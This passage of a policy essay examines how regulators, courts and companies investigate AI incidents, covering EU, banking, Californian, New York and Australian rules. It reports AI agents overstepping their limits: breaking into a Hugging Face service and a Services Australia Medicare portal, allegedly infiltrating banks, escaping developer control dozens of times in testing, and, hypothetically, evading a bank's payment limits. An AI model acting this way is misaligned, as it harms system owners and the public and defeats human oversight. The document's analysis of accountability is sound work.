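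Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, request access to it, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This is the closest the act comes to independent verification of a reconstruction, because the experts could rerun an incident without relying on the developer's analysis. However, the Commission does not have to appoint them, and the purpose of an evaluation is to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, which may not require finding the cause of one incident. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

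Many of the incidents of 2026 may also fall outside the act. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers it, while a regulator could reply that an attack on another company's live servers took place in real-world conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already a commercial product.

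### Root causes at banks

DORA has the most explicit rules on root causes, although it does not mention language models. Article 17 requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to identify, document and address the root causes of their computer incidents. After a major disruption, Article 13 requires a review of what caused it and of how well the company responded, including the quality and speed of any forensic analysis.

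Suppose a bank's AI agent sends 4,000 payments twice. Staff notice at 09:00 and classify the incident as major at 11:00. The bank must notify its regulator by 15:00, send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice, and send a final report that includes the root cause within a month of the fuller one.

The EU's reporting form sorts root causes into malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. These categories suit a server crash better than an agent's actions. If the agent found a way around a limit on duplicate payments, the bank might tick "system failure", although the software worked as designed, or "process failure", because someone had given the agent too much access. A regulator who counted incidents by category could miss that agents at several banks were evading the same kind of limit.

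DORA also gives banks audit rights that most customers of AI companies lack. When a bank depends on a supplier for a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to let the bank, a third party it appoints and its regulator inspect and audit the supplier. The contract must also oblige the supplier to help when its service causes an incident. A bank could use these clauses to obtain an AI developer's logs and give them to an outside analyst. DORA does not require the bank to do so, and how much access it gets in practice will depend on its bargaining power.

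The bank's own employees can therefore write the root cause analysis with the same AI tool that failed, and no outsider has to check it. Regulators can demand data and inspect the premises under Article 50, so the bank has some reason to write an analysis it can defend.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

SB 53 requires a developer of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to give a cause.

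SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it did not qualify as a loss of control. OpenAI may have had to report it under the provision on deception, but a lawyer could argue either side. SB 53 does not require even the short description for an event that doesn't qualify.

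New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident. A shorter deadline gets a warning to officials sooner but makes the first account less reliable. Outside investigators had not seen any transcripts 72 hours after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Officials who treat the explanation in a 72-hour report as settled will often be wrong, so the report is best read as a notice that something happened.

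### Why an annual audit is not an investigation

Several proposals would bring outside auditors into AI companies, but an audit usually examines whether a company follows its own procedures over a period, while an incident investigation tests an explanation of one event. An auditor could confirm that a company writes a postmortem for every serious failure, has two people sign it and stores it for five years, without checking whether any of the postmortems are correct.

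In 2025, California legislators introduced two bills on the quality of outside checks on AI systems in general. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. A certificate issued before an incident could have made an investigation less likely, because the defence did not depend on what had gone wrong.

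Pre-release testing would not establish the cause of an incident either, but it could give investigators a baseline. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have required developers to put advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. If a model had left its sandbox in 1% of government tests and did so in 40% of reruns after an incident, investigators would know to look for what had changed.

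A British proposal comes closer to requiring a test of the account itself. A House of Commons committee has called for a regulator with legal powers to require independent verification of developers' safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A developer's statement that it found and fixed the cause of an incident is arguably a safety claim, so the regulator might be able to order a test of it. The committee also found that Britain has no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The proposal would take effect only if ministers adopted it and Parliament passed a bill.

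### Machine-written accounts in American courts

An automated reconstruction may also reach a court, where the judge decides whether the jury can see it. In August 2025, a committee of the US federal courts published a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence for public comment. Under current rules, an expert witness must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party that submits software output without an expert might avoid that test. Rule 707 would apply the same standard to such output, except output from simple scientific instruments such as thermometers.

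Suppose a delivery company sues the developer of an AI agent that cancelled its orders, and the developer offers a timeline and root cause written by a language model. Under the draft rule, the developer would have to show that the method was probably reliable and that the model was given enough of the evidence. A judge might ask why the court should trust a tool that, in benchmarks, names the right service 90% of the time but often gets the links between services wrong, particularly if the dispute is about those links. The judge could also ask whether the model was given the delivery company's server log or only the developer's transcripts.

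Under the proposed rule, a judge who does not depend on the failed system would check the evidence, whereas courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly. However, the rule would apply only to disputes that reach a US federal court. The judge would also decide only whether the evidence was reliable enough for the jury to consider, which is a lower standard than whether it was true. The comment period closed on 16 February 2026, and under the usual timetable for federal rules, the change could not take effect before December 2027.

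US litigation law imposes a duty to preserve evidence, which SB 53 does not. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant records, including logs it would normally delete. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. The duty begins only when the company can foresee a lawsuit, and short-lived logs may already be gone by then.

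### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and messages to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
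| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email almost 36 hours later |
| 14 September | The agency begins to check whether the weakness is real |

A 15-day deadline like the EU's would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent one. It would not have shortened the 54 days before the company recorded the incident, because such deadlines start when a company becomes aware of one. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened that delay.

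OpenAI's email briefly reconstructed the incident. OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, had read some program files and settings, and had created a small test file. It also said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information. Services Australia could test the account of how the agent got in by confirming the weakness on its own server. To test the finding about personal information, someone had to compare the portal's logs with the agent's transcript.

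Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the Australian government had started a forensic investigation with help from its cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The directorate could check OpenAI's account against records OpenAI did not control. But the portal was old and may not have logged everything the investigators needed.

The government also ordered a "rapid review" of its own arrangements and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Services Australia, whose portal failed, helped conduct the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which quotes the official recommendations, notes that the government did not publish the findings. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the "clear indication" was that the agent had obtained no personal details. Readers cannot tell how much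 of that conclusion is based on the forensic work and how much on OpenAI's email.

Press reports differed on what the Australian government had agreed to. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* stated that Australia would make companies report rogue models immediately. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the published review created no reporting duty and set no start date. The review's wording supports EconoTimes, since recommendation 3 asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". But Albanese promised mandatory reporting, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, so both articles may prove right.

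Recommendation 4 proposes protection for companies that report promptly, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules. Those rules restrict how the government can use information that a company shares about a cyber incident, including against that company. The American aviation system encourages openness in a similar way. Recommendation 8 asks officials to explore a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. A developer charged with this offence would have to defend its account of the failure in court and make the disclosures that requires, but the prospect of a charge could also make engineers less willing to write down what they think went wrong.

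The government is also considering six duties for AI companies, including security controls, rapid notification and independent evaluation of their models. Bot Mutiny's list of these duties doesn't include preserving a model after an incident or letting outsiders test the explanation of what happened. An evaluator in 2027 would learn little about the agent that entered the portal in June 2026 by examining OpenAI's current model, and could examine the earlier version only if OpenAI had kept it.

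Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board might fill part of this gap. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Our offer* briefing reports the appointment of the board, which will review significant cyber incidents and recommend improvements. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, the board does not assign blame, and it can require an organisation to produce documents if a voluntary request fails. This resembles an accident investigator's role, although documents alone would not let the board rerun a model.

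### What compulsory powers add

The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes announced a criminal investigation before the facts were public. Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reported that the investigation, announced on 18 November 2026, has OpenAI and other AI companies as its subjects and concerns the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents".

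Very little is known about the events. Mayes did not name the other companies or the banks, and Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the agents did inside the banks or identified any affected customers. The investigation may not lead to charges. The case is useful here mainly because of the powers a criminal investigation gives the state.

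Prosecutors can have a grand jury subpoena records and can ask a judge for a search warrant. They can use these powers on both the banks and the AI companies, so they can compare a bank's server logs with an agent's transcript even if neither organisation wants to share them. They can also demand records from several developers to look for a common cause, such as a shared contractor. A company cannot refuse a subpoena on the ground that its records would incriminate it, although individual employees can decline to testify against themselves. Anyone who deletes logs to obstruct the investigation risks a separate charge. Wijk and colleagues negotiated the scope of their questions with OpenAI, which prosecutors do not have to do.

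California's case against OpenAI suggests that a state can learn much more about AI incidents than the public can. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to Infobae, or about a third as many. The company may have supplied the larger figure voluntarily or in answer to the subpoena, and the two counts may use different definitions.

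The larger count, 80, comes from OpenAI's own reporting, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stressed that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's statement called them "80 known incidents", which sounds firmer. The state can subpoena OpenAI's number, but checking whether it is complete requires someone to search the logs in a way that OpenAI did not choose.

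Bonta has also proposed a root cause, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. If that is right, a culture peculiar to OpenAI explains less of the problem, though companies under similar commercial pressure may share a culture too. Transcripts cannot settle whether culture was the cause, but internal messages and sworn testimony might, for example by establishing who knew about the warning signs in June and why the tests continued. No court has yet ruled on any of Bonta's allegations.

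California's two claims, for unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on general law and not on a duty to investigate AI incidents. The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day reviewing its logs. A court could count violations in other ways. The state also wants an order changing the company's practices and the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct, which would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty.

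Compulsory powers do not guarantee a good reconstruction. Prosecutors look for evidence of an offence, so they may have no reason to pursue a technical cause that nobody could be charged with. Grand jury proceedings are secret, and if Mayes decides against charges, the public may never get an account. Her investigators would also need people who can read agent transcripts and rerun models. Without them, the state could end up relying on an analysis agent from one of the companies under investigation to interpret petabytes of logs.

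### What companies have promised

Companies' voluntary commitments go further than the law in some respects, but none of the published ones guarantees an independent test of every serious incident. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is not legally enforceable. An external auditor could in principle be asked to test an incident account, but the commitment to have an auditor is closer to the periodic audits in the California bills than to a right to investigate a particular failure.

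In its September framework for disclosing incidents, OpenAI promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Claims Journal reported. The promise covers what the company tells the public, but leaves OpenAI to decide what counts as an incident and how to explain it. Bonta's two figures suggest that the way incidents are counted can make a large difference.

Embedded evaluators are a more substantial commitment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) to bring in outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since announced the first phase of its embedded assessments, and Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR on its hacking incidents. Evaluators already inside a company when something goes wrong can ask for the model version and logs before either is lost, without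 first having to negotiate access.

Evaluators' independence depends on their contract with the company. If the company can refuse them a transcript or end their access after a critical report, it keeps much of the control it had before. A stronger contract would let evaluators order a model preserved without the company's consent, choose their own samples from the full logs, and publish a list of every request the company refused. A regulator or court could use that list to decide what to demand.
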